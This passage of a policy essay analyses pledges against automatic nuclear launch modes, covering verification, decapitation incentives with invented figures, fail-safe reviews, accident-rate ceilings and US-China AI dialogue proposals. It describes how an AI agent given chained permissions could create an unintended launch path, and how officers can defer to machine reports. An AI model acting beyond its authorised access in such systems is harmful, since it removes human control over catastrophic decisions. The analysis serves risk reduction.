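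There is much less evidence about contracts and training, partly because governments keep nuclear command contracts secret. The detargeting agreement is one pledge that changed daily practice, because under it the US Air Force retargeted its Minuteman missiles at the ocean.

The convention did give some American insiders an argument when officials disputed whether the CIA could copy a Soviet germ bomblet, but the project went ahead. In the Soviet Union, tens of thousands of people worked in a banned programme for more than a decade before Pasechnik defected. The convention mattered more after he talked, because it made what he described a treaty violation and not just a military secret. That gave London and Washington better grounds for confronting Gorbachev.

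Far fewer people would know about an automatic mode, so the wording of the pledge would matter. An engineer told to connect the explosion detectors to the order unit could object that the government had promised "no launch order without a human act at the time". A promise of "human control" would be a weaker basis for objecting, because a superior could answer that the leader controls the switch.

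The idea that a pledge creates a penalty for later lies has the weakest support. Moscow denied the truth about Sverdlovsk for thirteen years. It dropped its no-first-use pledge in 1993 and disowned its promises on tactical weapons in 2004, and neither step seems to have harmed it much. The penalty for lying would be greatest after a mistaken launch by a banned mode, when it could no longer prevent anything.

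### Fear of a rival and fear of an accident

How much verification a ban on automatic launch modes needs depends on why states want the ban. One reason is fear that a rival will gain an advantage. If an automatic mode made a state's threats more effective, each side would be tempted to have one, especially if the other had none. A pledge would then work only if each side could detect cheating by the other, as with limits on missiles.

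The other reason is fear that any automatic mode, including one's own, could start a war by mistake. A state with this fear is better off without the mode whatever its rival does. If the rival cheats, cheating in return would only increase that risk.

In the earlier formula for deterring a cheat, the gain from hiding an automatic launch mode, *G*, is negative if the mode is a net burden to its owner. The state then has reason to comply even if nobody could ever catch it cheating.

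Other governments would still have cause to worry. A missile launched by mistake kills people in another country, and a government will probably give those deaths less weight than the deaths of its own citizens. It may therefore accept a risk of accident that other governments would find intolerable. They would want some assurance, though less than if the government making the pledge stood to gain from cheating.

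Most of what outsiders know fits the second reason better. Soviet leaders rejected the early design of Perimeter partly because people might not have been able to stop it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to machines, now or later. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an AI that launches by itself but have made no formal commitment to renounce one. An easy disavowal is weak evidence, because a government that meant to build an automatic launch mode could disavow it just as easily.

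### Planning for the worst

A rival might refuse to take any of this on trust. Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both work on nuclear policy, discuss this problem in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter on what AI specialists can learn from arms control. Panda (2026) says that the greater a technology's possible consequences, the harder it becomes for governments to rule out the worst case. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never really left American planning. Good verification helps governments avoid planning for the worst, but an unverified pledge does little to help.

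The size of this cost depends on what assuming the worst would lead a government to do. If American planners assume that Russia has more missiles than it admits, they have a reason to build more of their own, but assuming that Russia has an automatic launch mode gives them no reason to build one, because it would not protect anybody. The sensible response is to be more careful about attacking Russian command posts, which is a good idea anyway. The assumption becomes dangerous if it leads planners to look for ways to disable the suspected system first, because Russia could mistake the attempt for the start of an attack.

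Panda and McKeon also think the main obstacles to strong verification have been political, though technology has limited it too. They recommend doing the technical work now, before an agreement looks likely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. For command software, experts from rival states could begin with an invented order unit, which has no secrets to protect.

### A leader who expects to be killed

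A state's own interest in complying is tested most by the threat of a *decapitation* strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership before it can order retaliation. A leader who fears one may want a machine that will retaliate if the leadership is killed.

Suppose the mode is secret, so that it deters nobody and can only retaliate. Let *q* be the chance of a decapitation strike, *f* the chance that the human chain of command then fails to respond, and *R* the value the leader places on retaliating. Let *a* be the chance that the mode launches by mistake, and *W* the loss from the war that would follow. The leader has reason to do without the mode as long as

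```
a × W > q × f × R      which means      R / W < a / (q × f)
```

The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Quiet year | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decapitation strike (*q*) | 1% | 30% |
| Chance that the human chain then fails (*f*) | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the mode is needed (*q* × *f*) | 0.1% | 15% |
| Chance of a mistaken launch (*a*) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| The mode is worth having if retaliation matters at least this much, compared with avoiding a mistaken war | 1/10 | 1/150 |

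A leader would have to care a great deal about revenge to want the automatic launch mode in the quiet year, but in the crisis a slight preference for retaliating is enough, even though a mistaken launch is ten times as likely. Better engineering makes the mode more tempting, because one that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, is less likely to launch by mistake, so its owner has less reason to leave it off.

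The right-hand column may describe some states better than others. Su and colleagues describe how a state can be driven to automate more of its nuclear forces by fear of missing a fast or stealthy attack, or of falling behind technologically. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) similarly expect that states that feel strategically disadvantaged may accept more risk from AI if it helps them decide faster or catch up. A pledge is therefore worth more from a secure government than from one that expects to be attacked.

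A government can also reduce *f* without an automatic mode by deploying submarines that an enemy cannot find, adding reserve command posts, and giving officers authority to act if the capital is destroyed. Lin makes a similar point about a state's nuclear forces as a whole. A country without missiles in vulnerable silos, for instance, has less reason to launch on warning. Rivals can lower *q* by not threatening each other's leaders and command systems.

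### Reviews that a state carries out on itself

A government can inspect its own command system without a rival's permission, and the secrecy that keeps foreign inspectors out is much less of an obstacle to domestic inspectors with the right clearance. They could trace every wire into an order unit, demand proofs about its software and test whether officers think before they turn a key.

A *fail-safe review* is an independent, periodic review that examines whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States began one in 1990 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. It reportedly led to a coded lock on American missile submarines, whose crews could previously have launched without a code from outside. Congress ordered another review in the defence act for 2022, covering command and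 warning systems as well as the weapons.

In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for reviews that cover AI in every nuclear-armed state. Its author, Isabelle Williams, warns that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. She adds that the people who build the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand the AI. She wants reviews to cover command systems as well as the AI used in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, which may shape what a leader believes in a crisis.

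Such a review would be most useful for finding an automatic launch mode that nobody meant to build. Suppose one contractor lets a planning program send messages to the order unit, and another later gives an AI agent permission to operate the planning program. Together, these changes may create an automatic mode, though neither does so alone. A government with such a mode would be breaking its pledge without knowing it, and would want to find out. Kimball mentions the related danger that, if nuclear and conventional networks are merged, a badly configured program for conventional forces might cause accidental nuclear use.

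A review can do little to stop a leader who wants an automatic launch mode, because the leader can usually choose the reviewers or keep them out of one bunker. A review also reassures other states only indirectly. They may learn that it took place and perhaps who led it, but most of the findings will stay secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a national method for judging such risks, partly because researchers have focused more on how AI might upset the strategic balance than on other questions about AI. It acknowledges that countries may be unable to verify human control over each other's weapons.

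### A ceiling on the chance of an accident

Saltini and Pan suggest that states go further and commit to keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year, with or without AI.

The idea comes from nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe specific safety features for reactors. After a study in 1975, and more so after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they began to estimate how likely each kind of accident was. By 1986 they had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. With such a benchmark, a regulator can let the operator choose the equipment, as long as the result is safe enough.

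Analysts would estimate the risk of a launch by drawing an *event tree*, which starts with an error, such as an AI reporting missiles that do not exist, and follows it through each safeguard that might catch it. Saltini and Pan describe the method without figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose false reports arise twice a year, backup systems miss 1 in 100 of them, officers miss 1 in 100 of those, and the leader orders a launch on 1 in 1,000 of the reports that get through.

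| Arrangement | Calculation | Accidental launches |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards work independently | 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 | 1 in 5,000,000 years |
| Officers trust the backup systems and miss half of what these miss | 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Automatic mode left on all year, with no officers or leader | 2 × 0.01 | 1 in 50 years |

Even the first arrangement exceeds the proposed ceiling. In the second, officers remain in the loop but defer to the machine, which makes an accident fifty times as likely. A ban on automatic modes would not cover this case. Saltini and Pan have this problem in mind when they warn that a promise to keep humans in the loop can create a false sense of security.

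The figures are hard to check. The nine nuclear-armed states have together had nuclear weapons for roughly 500 years, counting each state's years separately, with no known accidental launch. By a standard statistical rule, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 170 per year. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 10,000,000 from experience alone would take about 30 million years without an accident. Any estimate that low has to come from multiplying guesses about individual safeguards, and it will be badly wrong if those safeguards can fail together.

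Saltini and Pan accept that the method doesn't account well for human and organisational failings, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That seems right for a government studying its own system. But as a promise to others, the ceiling is at least as hard to check as a ban, because a rival would have to trust both the host's figures and its description of its safeguards.

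A ceiling alone would also permit an automatic mode. American regulators explain their approach with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. A government could similarly argue that its explosion detectors were reliable enough to do without an officer. The ceiling would work better if states also had to meet the rule that a human must act.

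### Explaining human control to a rival

States can also tell each other how people control their nuclear command systems, without showing any code. They could say which steps require a person to act, how many people must agree, what information those people have besides the computer's recommendation, and how they train to question it. A rival could not confirm the answers but could still learn something from vague or inconsistent ones, and some governments might discover that they had no good answer.

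The General Assembly asked for part of this in December 2025. According to Kimball, its resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that command systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Like section 1638, the resolution covers only systems that contain AI.

Kimball's own proposals, which he presented to a meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026, are more specific. He wants nuclear-armed states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems, which would block any step towards nuclear use until a human approved it. AI would not choose nuclear targets. States would report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI they use in nuclear command and on their safeguards. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give the people making the decisions more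 time. In September the Arms Control Association added independent audits to the list. The audits would come closest to verification, if the auditors were independent of the government they were auditing.

That same month, two specialists from an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published proposals for Washington and Beijing. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control",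 so that the two governments could not use the term for different amounts of automation.

The limits on cyberattacks would be as hard to verify as a ban on automatic launch, but they address one motive for automating launch, a leader's fear of losing control of the weapons. The definition would be useful too, and the American and Chinese teams have been laying the groundwork for it by compiling parallel lists of AI terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the American list.

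The hotline may go unanswered in a crisis. Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, according to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, and Lonergan (2026) compares the two official accounts of the meeting in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* In its account, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", while the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident-reporting channel similar to Jiang's hotline. Neither passage on AI that she quotes mentions nuclear weapons. She notes that the arrangements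 include no verification or enforcement, and thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures than as arms control.

It is not settled whether the US-China AI dialogue should cover nuclear command. In May, CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, urged Trump to reaffirm human control and have experts from both countries discuss AI in nuclear operations. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices between delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts. Such an exchange could still cover how each side tests that a program cannot act without approval, which is an ordinary engineering question except when it concerns missiles. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary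 Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue.
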